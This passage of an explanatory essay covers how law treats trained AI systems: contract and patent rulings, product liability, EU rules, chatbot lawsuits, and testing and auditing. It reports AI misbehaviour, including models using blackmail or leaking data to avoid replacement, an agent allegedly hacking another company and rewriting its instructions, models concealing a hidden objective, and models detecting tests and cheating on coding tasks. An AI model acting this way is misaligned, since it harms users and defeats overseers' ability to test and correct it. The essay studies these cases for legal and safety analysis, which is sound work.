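The Commission's examples suggest that the definition was not meant to pick out systems with aims. A spam filter trained on labelled emails counts as an AI system. The Commission excludes a chess program that searches ahead using a hand-written evaluation of positions, which it classes as a classical heuristic, although such a program has one of the most clearly represented goals of any software. The OECD, by contrast, discusses the chess computer Deep Blue as a symbolic AI system. The Commission also excludes systems whose performance a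 basic statistical rule could match, so the two-parameter neuron would probably not count either.

The phrase "implicit objectives" therefore seems to be mainly a catch-all, so that a company cannot escape the Act by pointing out that it never wrote an objective into its chatbot. The wording allows for learned goals without committing the EU to the view that any system has them.

The Act also covers systems that keep learning after release, although a system doesn't have to do so to count as AI. The OECD warns that later learning can invalidate earlier safety assurances, because they would have to cover every future version of the system under all possible future data. EASA avoids this problem in aviation by not accepting online learning.

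### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

In a Singapore contract case, *Quoine v B2C2*, judges had to decide whose state of mind to consider when a program had acted. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange through a program that quoted prices automatically. In April 2017, after a technical failure at the exchange, the program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Its programmer had set an extreme fallback price for when the program lacked market data. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

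One of Quoine's defences was unilateral mistake, a doctrine under which a contract may be invalid if one side was mistaken about an important term and the other side knew it. But programs had made these contracts while nobody at B2C2 was watching. The trial judge, quoted in SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?*, decided that for "deterministic computer programs" the court should consider what the programmer knew and intended when he wrote the relevant part of the program.

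Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal, then decided the case in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). As RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains, the majority also looked to the programmer, because an algorithm is bound by the parameters the programmer sets and will generally do only what it was programmed to do. They asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept such an offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of the mistake. They rejected Quoine's defence.

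According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the Court of Appeal considered the programmer's knowledge from the time of programming up to the moment the contract was formed, whereas the trial judge had considered only his knowledge when he wrote the program. Anything the programmer learned later is irrelevant. Quoine relied on an email that he sent the morning after the trades, with a subject line about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) notes that this could show at most what he thought once he knew about the trades.

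This reasoning depends on a person having written the rule that set the price. Suppose B2C2 had instead trained a neural network to trade, using profit as the reward, and the network had learned to quote absurd prices whenever a rival's data feed failed. A programmer would have written the training code and chosen the reward, but might never have thought of the tactic. The judges confined their approach to deterministic programs, so they left open whose knowledge would count in such a case, and as of what date. It might be the person who wrote the reward, the one who chose the training data, or the one who decided to deploy the network. A court might also find that no one had the relevant knowledge.

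"Deterministic" isn't an ideal word for the boundary, because a trading network with frozen weights can also give the same output for the same input every time. But its programmer didn't set the parameters that produce its prices and may be unable to say what it will do. The majority's reason for looking at the programmer is therefore much weaker for a trained network, even a deterministic one.

The longer period could matter a great deal for trained systems. If a tester saw the network's tactic after training and the firm launched it anyway, the firm would have known about the tactic before any contract was formed. That knowledge might count under the Court of Appeal's approach, but it would not under the trial judge's, which focuses on the time when the program was written. This argument extends the case by analogy and applies only to contracts, since liability for physical harm follows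 other rules.

### Who writes a neural network's rules?

In a patent dispute, British judges considered who or what wrote a trained network's rules. The British company Emotional Perception AI had applied to patent a system that recommends music by its emotional effect instead of its genre. The system uses two networks. The first assigns each track a position in an abstract space based on a description such as "sad" or "relaxing", so that tracks with similar descriptions lie close together. The second assigns positions based on physical properties such as tone, speed and loudness. Training compares pairs of tracks. If two tracks have similar descriptions but the second network places them far apart, training adjusts that network's weights to bring them closer. After many such pairs, the engineers freeze the second network, which can then find tracks with a similar feel from the sound alone.

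The Patents Act 1977 excludes "a program for a computer … as such" from patent protection. The company argued that its trained network wasn't a program, because no programmer had written out the steps it follows. In June 2022 Phil Thorpe, a hearing officer at the UK Intellectual Property Office, disagreed. In a description close to the calibration view, he wrote that the "programmer defines the problem and the training approach" and that the network builds a suitable model within those limits.

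The High Court reversed his decision in November 2023. Mann (2023), in *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*, stressed that the network had learned to recognize similar music without any human telling it how. The judge accepted that a program carried out the training, but the company hadn't tried to patent that program. Mishcon de Reya's *Patentability of artificial neural networks* summarizes the ruling as finding that no program was running once training was over, because the network operated according to how it had trained itself and not on instructions from a human.

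The Court of Appeal took the opposite view in July 2024. Lord Justice Birss defined a computer as a machine that processes information and a program as a set of instructions for a computer to do something (quoted in Winlow, 2024, *An Emotional Roller-Coaster*). The weights count as a program under this definition because different weights would make the same machine process information differently. They don't have to be a series of "if-then" statements. They can also be set by training, since a computer generates part of any ordinary program too when it compiles the programmer's code into a form the machine can run.

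The comparison with compiling shows that something can be a program even if a computer produced its final form, but it is less helpful for working out who decided what the program does. A compiler preserves the logic of the code a person wrote, so an engineer can trace the machine's behaviour back to that code. Training produces logic that nobody coded. Even so, the court treats weights as closer to source code than to an engine's settings.

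Birss also held that a neural network is itself a computer. A commentary from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, NTU (2025), objected that a network is a mathematical model and, like code on a USB drive, can't do anything until someone runs it on hardware.

In *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents*, decided on 11 February 2026, the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that an artificial neural network is the program and that whatever machine runs it is the computer. The court defined a program as a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow "to produce desired manipulations of data". This definition covers both a network in software and one whose frozen weights a manufacturer has built into a circuit. According to IPPT's digest of the judgment, *Artificial Neural Networks are "programs for computers"* (2026), the justices saw no justification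 for a legal distinction between instructions created by a computer and those created by a human.

The company still won its appeal. The justices abandoned the test that courts in England and Wales had used for 20 years and adopted the European Patent Office's approach, under which a claim counts as an invention if it involves any physical hardware, however ordinary. A network has to run on hardware, so the company's system wasn't a program "as such". The justices sent the application back to the patent office to decide whether it met the other requirements. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit regarding the patentability of AI* records that the office refused it again on 1 October 2026, this time for lack of an inventive step. The company's counsel complained of "archaic thinking", according to World IP Review's *UKIPO's veto of Emotional Perception patent is 'not good for the economy'*.

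The UK Supreme Court decided that the origin of a trained network's rules makes no difference for this part of patent law. It did not decide that people write those rules. Origin can matter under the EU's AI Act, because recital 12 excludes systems that run only on "rules defined solely by natural persons". A program written entirely by hand may therefore fall outside the AI Act, while UK patent law treats it the same way as a trained network. The two laws don't conflict, because the EU wanted to regulate systems that infer how to produce their outputs, whereas the British judges only had to interpret the word "program".

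None of these rulings settles whether a trained system has goals. A set of instructions can make a computer add up invoices or search for a winning move in chess, so someone who holds the calibration view can't cite the fact that a network is a program as proof that it has no aims. The Supreme Court's phrase "desired manipulations" doesn't settle the question either, because the warehouse robot's network is a program in the court's sense even though nobody desired the trip to the east wall, just as a spreadsheet with a bug is still a program.

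The High Court's language gives no more support to the goal-formation view, because a system can work out its own criteria, in the court's sense, while people set its objective. Mondaq's *Artificial neural networks (AI) not excluded from patentability* quotes the judge's reference to "technical criteria which the system has worked out for itself", which were criteria for judging which tracks sound alike. The company had chosen the objective of making distances between sounds match distances between descriptions, and the network worked out how to achieve it.

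## Liability for behaviour that training produced and nobody intended

Suppose the company sells its warehouse robot to a firm whose charging dock is at the west end of the building. When the battery runs low, the robot heads east, into a packing area reserved for people on foot. It goes round a pallet and slows for two packers. Then a delivery driver steps backwards from behind some crates. The robot brakes at once, but the driver falls over it and breaks her wrist. Every component worked and the robot drove well, but it should have gone west to the dock.

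The driver can sue the company for negligence if she can show that it didn't take reasonable care. She can also sue under product liability law, which often imposes strict liability, meaning that even a careful manufacturer may have to pay if its product was defective.

### Which kind of defect is a wrong goal?

American courts often start from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which sets out three kinds of defect. The American Law Institute, which wrote it, is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, so each state's courts choose how much of it to follow.

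A product has a manufacturing defect if it "departs from its intended design", like a bicycle with one bad weld. The seller is liable for such a defect even if it took all possible care, so the driver would prefer to claim this kind. She can argue for it on either view of training. On the goal-formation view, nobody designed the robot to seek the east wall, so it has departed far from its intended design. On the calibration view, training adjusts the robot during production, and here the adjustment came out wrong, as when a scale leaves the factory with its zero in the wrong place.

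Neither argument is very good, because the "intended design" is the plan for making the product, not the result the company hoped for. If a car rolls over in sharp bends and every car of that model matches the drawings, the fault is in the drawings, even though the designers didn't want the car to roll over. Likewise, every robot of this model has exactly the weights the company approved. The driver would have a better case if the company had trained each robot separately and only hers, out of 50, had learned to go east rather than look for docks.

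A design defect is a better fit. The driver has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the robot not reasonably safe. One alternative is the same robot trained with docks on every side. This may require only a small change to the training data, since moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly changed that agent's behaviour. Another is a handwritten rule that stops the robot when it leaves its mapped routes.

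On the calibration view, the first alternative is easy to argue for, because the company only had to tune the robot over a wider range. On the goal-formation view, the company can reply that the extra aisles might have replaced "go east" with another wrong goal, such as following yellow tape. A court should consider that risk, but it is speculative and has no bearing on the stopping rule.

A product can also be defective because it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings. On the calibration view, the company should have stated the robot's operating range, as an instrument maker does, by warning that the robot had trained only in aisles with the dock at the east end and should be tested before use. On the goal-formation view, the company may know only that the robot could have learned a goal other than the intended one. A label reading "may pursue unintended outcomes" would be of little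 use to a warehouse manager. Under the Restatement, a warning also generally doesn't excuse a seller who could reasonably have made the product safer.

The driver may not need to choose among the three. The Restatement also allows a jury to infer a defect from the accident itself, if such accidents ordinarily result from defects and nothing else fully explains this one. A robot that drives away from its charger when its battery is low has failed at an obvious function, which is good evidence of a defect.

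### What a careful company would have foreseen

For negligence, the company's conduct matters. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test that courts and economists still use. A precaution is required if

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

Suppose 20 of the 200 robots the company sells go to buildings where the dock isn't at the east end. Each has a 5% chance of causing an injury that costs $100,000, so the expected loss is 20 × 0.05 × $100,000 = $100,000. If the extra training aisles would have cost $40,000 to build, the company was negligent not to build them.

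The two views can lead to different estimates of the probability of harm. An engineer who sees the robot as an instrument used outside its range might expect it to dither or stop in an unfamiliar building, which would be a nuisance but fairly safe. An engineer who thinks it has learned a goal would expect it to go to the wrong place, through whatever is in the way. Shah and colleagues' experiment with the coloured spheres supports the second engineer's caution, since the agent that skilfully followed a bad partner did much worse than the one that got stuck. The goal-formation view therefore tends to raise the standard of care.

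The company will probably reply that nobody could have known the robot had learned "go east". But courts generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. It was foreseeable that a robot trained with every dock on one side might go to the wrong place in a different building, and that someone might fall over it there. Researchers have published experiments on this failure since 2022. A company that believes training produces unpredictable goals will also find it harder to claim it was surprised by one.

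### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It uses one test instead of three categories of defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Software counts as a product under the directive, even if it isn't part of a machine and customers use it only over the internet. The directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, so a chatbot company is in much the same position as a robot maker. But information isn't a product, so the directive doesn't cover bad advice in an e-book. Judges will have to decide whether bad advice from a chatbot is more like a fault in a machine or bad advice in a book. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied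 outside a commercial activity.

A court considers all the circumstances when judging whether the robot is defective, including reasonably foreseeable use. Using a warehouse robot in a second warehouse is highly foreseeable. Under Article 7(2)(c), the court also considers the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. This would matter if the robot had kept training in the customer's aisles and developed a bias toward the east wall there, but not if its weights were frozen.

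A recital adds that a manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designs a product with the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour". Recitals guide interpretation but don't impose duties of their own, and this one is mainly about learning after sale. Still, it leaves manufacturers little room to argue that they aren't liable because the system learned the behaviour on its own. Like the goal-formation view, it allows for a product coming to behave in ways its maker never expected.

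Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after sale. They lose that defence if the defect comes from software that they still control, for instance because they supply its updates. If continued learning changes a product substantially, it legally counts as a new product from that moment, and the ten-year limit on claims restarts.

The driver still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, which could be very hard with a neural network. But once she has made her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in a form that is easy to understand. Several presumptions also help her, though the company may rebut each of them.

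| What the driver shows | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence when required | A defect | It withholds the plans of the training aisles |
| The robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm | A defect | It lacks a log that the law requires |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use | A defect | It drives away from a dock in plain view |
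| The robot is defective, and the harm is typical of the defect | A causal link | A person falls over a robot that has strayed into a walkway |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | She can't explain the network, but the robot goes east in repeated tests |

The last presumption matters most for trained systems. The directive names machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system's characteristics make her case hard to prove.

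The driver does not have to show whether the robot had learned the goal of reaching the east wall or was only following its compass. In either case, the robot was in the packing area and the company is liable.

Under the *development-risk defence*, a company isn't liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company itself knew. The defence would fail for the robot's maker, because one trial in a building with a west dock would have exposed the problem.

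Emergent misalignment is a harder case. Experts didn't predict that fine-tuning a model on insecure code would make it praise dictators, but the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, and a few open-ended questions would have revealed it. A model that misbehaves only when a prompt resembles its training data might pass those questions, so its maker would have a better argument. Later research could weaken that argument, because the relevant period can include time when the manufacturer still controls the product. The directive also allows member states to remove the defence, although any new measure removing it must be limited to specific kinds of product and serve the public interest.

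The directive covers only some of the harm that AI can do. It lets people, but not companies, claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work, so the firm couldn't use the directive to claim for a damaged rack. It also excludes purely financial losses, such as those in the *Quoine* dispute over automated trades.

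### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for it because they know how it works and can control what it does. A machine that learns its own rules may act in ways that neither of them could predict, so holding them responsible would be unjust. We cannot sensibly blame the machine either. According to Matthias, we must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

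Matthias's argument applies more strongly to blame than to compensation. Strict liability already makes manufacturers pay for harm they didn't choose, on the ground that they profit from the product and can spread the cost. The argument also concerns control over the particular act. The robot's maker didn't control the turn east, but it did control training, testing and sale, which seems enough for a good deal of responsibility, at least when a reasonable test would have revealed the fault.

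The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) is a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales. It treats gaps in liability as a real possibility but proposes no reforms. It discusses causation and the mental element as separate difficulties. Causation normally involves asking whether the harm would have happened if the defendant had behaved properly. With an opaque model, it may be impossible to work out what a better-trained version would have done.

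Some legal claims and most serious crimes require a mental element, such as knowledge or intention. Suppose a company trains a sales agent on revenue, and the agent learns to tell customers that a product is waterproof when it isn't. Fraud generally requires someone who knows that a statement is false or doesn't care whether it is true. The agent may contain accurate information about the product, while nobody at the company knows what it has been telling customers. Unlike in the warehouse case, liability for fraud could therefore depend on whether the law can attribute a state of mind to the system.

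The Law Commission draws on both views in describing the technology. It calls machine-learning models complicated mathematical functions that don't understand their tasks as people do. But it also reports tests of 16 models in a simulated business, in which some used blackmail or leaked sensitive information when the company planned to replace them or its objectives conflicted with their assigned goals. They did so even when the company had expressly told them not to.

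The Law Commission raises the "potentially radical option" of granting AI some legal personality, because many of the legal problems arise partly from its lack of one. It adds that current systems may not be advanced enough to justify this. The idea has a precedent in companies, which are legal persons without being human. But the warehouse robot has no money, so the driver would gain nothing by winning a case against it unless the law forced somebody to fund or insure it. Its maker might also argue that the robot is the proper defendant.

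Jerrold Soh, a legal scholar in Singapore, thinks much of this debate starts from a mistake. In *Legal Dispositionism and Artificially-Intelligent Attributions* (2023), Soh draws on attribution theory, the psychology of how people explain behaviour. People tend to attribute too much to character and too little to circumstances. When a driver cuts in front of us, for example, we assume the driver is reckless before we consider that they may be rushing to hospital. Soh argues that lawyers make the same mistake when they attribute an outcome to an AI system's autonomous disposition and conclude that its makers can't be liable. On Soh's account, programming still constrains what an AI system does, and lawyers should look at the people and circumstances that shaped the system.

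This is a good criticism of the step from "the machine did it" to "nobody else did". It is less convincing as a reason to deny that trained systems have dispositions, since "it heads east" is a useful description of the robot. The law has long recognised that animals have dispositions without excusing their owners. In many places, an owner who knows that a dog tends to bite strangers is liable when it does, even if the owner was careful.

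In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin treat AI programs as agents that act for people and companies but have no intentions of their own. Laws that depend on intention could therefore regulate AI less strictly than a human doing the same job. Ayres and Balkin suggest that the law either ascribe intentions to the program, for instance by presuming that it intends the foreseeable results of its actions, or apply an objective standard such as reasonable care. In either case, the people and companies that design and use the program remain responsible.

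An objective standard would mean comparing the sales agent's statements with those of a reasonably careful salesperson, regardless of what the agent knew. This works whether or not the agent has a learned goal. However, it doesn't distinguish lies from mistakes, though we normally think lying is worse, and a penalty meant for fraud shouldn't depend only on whether a statement was careless. It is still a better basis for compensation than waiting for researchers to agree on what a network believes.

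Lavy, Munden and colleagues test the supposed gap against existing English law in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement on harms that nobody caused deliberately. The statement comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group chaired by a senior judge, and is an expert opinion that doesn't bind courts. The Law Gazette reports that it finds no conceptual reason why negligence can't apply to AI failures, although no court appears to have applied it to them so far. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the statement concludes that England doesn't need a special liability regime for AI.

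Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* explains that, under this analysis, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does autonomously. This is nearly the reverse of Matthias's conclusion. As Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* describes the statement, however, a developer is generally not liable when a bad actor misuses its AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer had the power to stop the misuse and should have used it but didn't.

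The drafters concede there may be gaps. Matthew Lavy, who led them, told the Law Gazette that harm can occur even when a decision to use AI was reasonable, and that Britain's strict liability statute doesn't cover pure software. The driver could therefore sue the maker of a physical robot under that statute, but someone harmed by a chatbot could not use it to sue the chatbot's developer.

Lavy considers the difficulty of proving causation more theoretical than real, because courts have dealt with hard cases before. In claims over mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, workers often couldn't prove which employer's asbestos had made them ill, and judges relaxed the normal test. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final statement expands on its earlier draft by discussing "material contribution", an approach under which a defendant can be liable for contributing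 to harm without being its only cause. This may well help, but that is a prediction, since judges haven't yet had such a case.

### How American chatbot suits describe training

American lawyers are already putting some of these arguments to courts. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked to its characters for months. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The judge also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

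The ruling decided only whether the case could go forward, so the judge assumed, without deciding, that the mother's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The ruling's distinction works well for a missing age check, which an engineer could add without changing the model. It works less well for a tendency to flatter users, which training puts in the same weights that produce every sentence. A lawyer could accurately call that tendency either a design defect or a pattern of expression.

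The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI in June, calls ChatGPT's sycophancy a "design feature". It describes training much as the calibration view does, saying that OpenAI adjusts the parameters that set ChatGPT's behaviour by processing large sets of data. This suits Florida's case, because a company that adjusts something is easy to hold responsible for the result. Yet Florida also alleges that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" murders, as one would say of an accomplice, and accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers by giving ChatGPT human characteristics, such as saying "I".

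Florida's claims include negligence, design defect and failure to warn. It argues that the design is defective on three grounds: ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, its dangers outweigh its benefits, and OpenAI could have used a reasonable alternative design. Arguing all three is sensible because Florida's Supreme Court refused in 2015 to make the Restatement's alternative-design test the state's rule.

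The alternatives Florida proposes are vague. One is a chatbot without the harmful features. Another is that OpenAI should have listened to its scientists and kept its safety teams, which describes a better-run company rather than a different product. Someone suing over a car can point to a stronger bracket. To do the same for a chatbot, a claimant would need to propose a different training set or reward, with evidence that the resulting model would be safer without being much less useful.

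In October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states coordinated the suits, share lawyers, and mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. They allege that its products encouraged violence, suicide and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. California sued in November, and KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. All of these claims are allegations rather than court findings.

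In a deception claim, a state only has to compare what the company told the public with how the product behaves, so it can avoid the argument over what training creates. Arguing that training is unpredictable doesn't help the company much, because if nobody can predict what training will produce, the company had no basis for promising that the result was safe.

The October suits also concern behaviour that looks more like the pursuit of a goal. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states accuse OpenAI of creating rogue models that hacked into other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new mission instructions. Part of the accusation rests on an incident discovered in July, in which an OpenAI agent hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The states say such risks were foreseeable. OpenAI replied that it has built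 safety protections for children into ChatGPT, and that its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July incident.

The states are suing OpenAI even though the agents allegedly wrote their own instructions, and they aren't asking a court to decide what the agents wanted. They may have trouble showing that consumer law applies at all. MLex (2026) reported in August that some observers saw a possible mismatch between consumer protection statutes and internal tests of products that aren't on sale. Iowa has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. The European directive could run into a similar problem, because it covers only products placed on the market or put into service, a requirement that negligence law doesn't have.

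Foreseeability means something different when a user does the harm. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. That argument depends on one person's intentions, so it wouldn't help the maker of the warehouse robot, because it isn't unusual for a delivery driver to step backwards.

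### When someone else fine-tunes the model

Many companies fine-tune a model that another company made. If the result does harm, each company can blame the other. The European Union's directive has a rule for this, written partly for repaired and refurbished goods. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes the law as adapting liability to the digital age and the circular economy.

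Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer of the modified product. Product safety rules may define what counts as substantial. Where they don't, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

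Fine-tuning on insecure code could meet both conditions if it turned a helpful assistant into one that recommends crimes. The size of the update makes no difference to this test. But if the original developer had listed that effect in its risk assessment, the change might not count as substantial, and the firm that fine-tuned the model might not become a manufacturer by this route.

Someone who modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part the modification didn't affect. This makes sense for a washing machine refurbished with a new motor and its old door, but it is hard to say what the parts of a neural network are. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the "toxic persona" feature came from the original training, and fine-tuning strengthened it. In a case like that, a court could reasonably hold both the original developer and the company that fine-tuned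 the model liable. The directive allows the injured person to claim the full amount from either.

Liability also depends on whether the manufacturer controls the modification. Under the directive, it does if it authorizes or consents to the change. GPT-4o's weights aren't public, so outsiders fine-tune it through OpenAI's own service. A developer that runs such a service may therefore remain liable for what its customers' training does. It would have a better defence if strangers had downloaded its weights and altered them.

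The European Commission uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to judge when a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act. In guidelines also from July 2025, the Commission indicates that the company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The company's duties as provider, such as documentation and a copyright policy, cover only the modification. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

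A common approximation shows how high this threshold is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that the model processes. When someone fine-tunes all of a model's parameters, the first two factors don't change, so only the number of tokens matters. Suppose the original developer used 10 trillion tokens. The one-third threshold would then be about 3.3 trillion. If each of the 6,000 insecure-code examples had 500 tokens, one pass through them would take 3 million tokens, roughly a millionth of the threshold.

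The fine-tuning runs that caused emergent misalignment would fall far below the compute threshold. A company might also exceed the threshold by using an enormous amount of compute to teach a model another language, yet leave its conduct almost unchanged.

The Commission's compute threshold has practical advantages. A company can estimate compute before it starts modifying a model, and a low threshold would impose paperwork on thousands of small firms that make harmless changes. A threshold based on effects would depend on tests, which some misaligned models can pass. But compute is a poor measure of whether a modified model is still the model its original developer tested.

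Staying below the one-third compute threshold doesn't protect a company from liability. The directive has no such threshold, and under the AI Act anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, can take on the provider's duties, however little training was involved. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's view that in England developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm downstream. An injured person would then have to seek compensation from the firm that fine-tuned the model or the firm that deployed it, and either may know much less than the original developer about what a small change can do.

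## How each view changes testing, correction and oversight

Before it sold the robot that tripped the delivery driver, the company could have run more trials. Suppose it ran 3,000 independent ones and the robot reached its dock every time. If the robot fails in a fraction *p* of trials, the probability of seeing no failures is

(1 − *p*)^3,000

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001, so the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same answer.

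That bound covers only situations like those in the trials. Suppose 5% of real use takes place in buildings with the dock at another end, the trials included no such building, and the robot always fails there because it has learned to go east. The true failure rate is then

0.95 × (0.001 or less) + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 5%

The true rate is 5%, fifty times the company's bound of 0.1%. Another 27,000 clean trials in the same aisles would lower the bound to 0.01% without changing the true rate.

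The company needed different trials more than it needed additional ones. If it had drawn them at random from real use, 59 trials would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing buildings. The chance that all 3,000 random trials would miss them is about one in 10⁶⁷. But a company can't sample use that hasn't happened yet, so before the sale it has to decide which situations to try.

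### Listing the conditions or looking for the goal

An engineer who holds the calibration view would list the conditions in which the robot may work, as aviation's learning assurance requires, and then gather data and run trials across all of them. The robot may not work in any other conditions, so the engineer must either include the 5% in the trials or exclude it from permitted use.

If the list produces 60 combinations of conditions, bounding the failure rate at 0.1% for each one separately would take 180,000 trials without a failure. The company also loses customers whose buildings fall outside the list, and it needs a way to stop the robot when it leaves the permitted conditions. Nobody could write such a list for a general chatbot.

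If the calibration view is wrong about the robot, the danger comes from whatever the list leaves out, such as yellow tape at every dock.

On the goal-formation view, the engineer should ask what goal the robot is pursuing and set up trials in which the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour. She learns more from one run in a building with a west dock than from another 3,000 runs in the old aisles. Such a trial is easy to set up once she has thought of the right candidate, but thinking of candidates is hard, and she never knows whether she has missed one.

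A capable language model adds another difficulty because it may be able to tell a test from real use. Being tested is then a condition that all the trials share, like the yellow tape. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for signs inside Claude Opus 4.6 that it represented its situation as a possible test. They trained one language model to turn a snapshot of the network's internal activity into a short text, and a second to rebuild the activity from that text. Both models scored better when the rebuilt activity was closer to the original.

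On 10 of 16 evaluations, these texts indicated that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the percentages are only good for comparing one evaluation with another. A model that suspects a test may also still behave as it would anywhere else.

Developers can make tests harder to recognize. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor the system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. Their "realism win rate", which measures how hard it is to tell an audit transcript from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on the coding tasks didn't change significantly. That is mildly reassuring about the older, less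 realistic tests, at least for this kind of cheating.

### Audits for a hidden objective

Researchers use auditing games to study whether auditors can find a goal that they haven't thought of in advance. In these games, one group trains a model with a known fault and another group tries to discover it.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model was trained in two stages. It first learned from text that included invented documents about a University of Oxford study. The study had supposedly found 52 preferences shared by all reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. These included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal what it was doing. Its hidden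 objective was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the model's hidden objective. That is a good result for the goal-formation view's approach to testing, but four teams are a small sample, and all of them were investigating a model that did have a hidden objective.

The game also shows what an engineer might miss by treating each fault as a separate error. She could notice the chocolate and retrain the model to leave it out, then notice the missing advice about doctors and correct that too. But she would not learn that both faults served the same goal, and the model would keep looking for other behaviors that reward models score highly.

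Games with human auditors are hard to repeat, because nobody can play twice without knowing the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore reports the same game with AI auditors. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and a way to search the training data won 13% of the time, and it tended to fixate on its early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Both rates may be too high, because the researchers had also used this game while developing the agent.

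A single auditing game might be unusually easy or hard. AuditBench has 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. An AI auditor that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The auditor had ten guesses per run and needed only one to be right.

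Tools that look inside the network did worse than the best prompting tools. They helped the auditor with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. With the stronger kind, they made the auditor slightly worse on average. The auditor also sometimes misread good evidence. It had summaries that directly described one model growing more cheerful as a conversation went on, but it mistook the cheerfulness for flattery.

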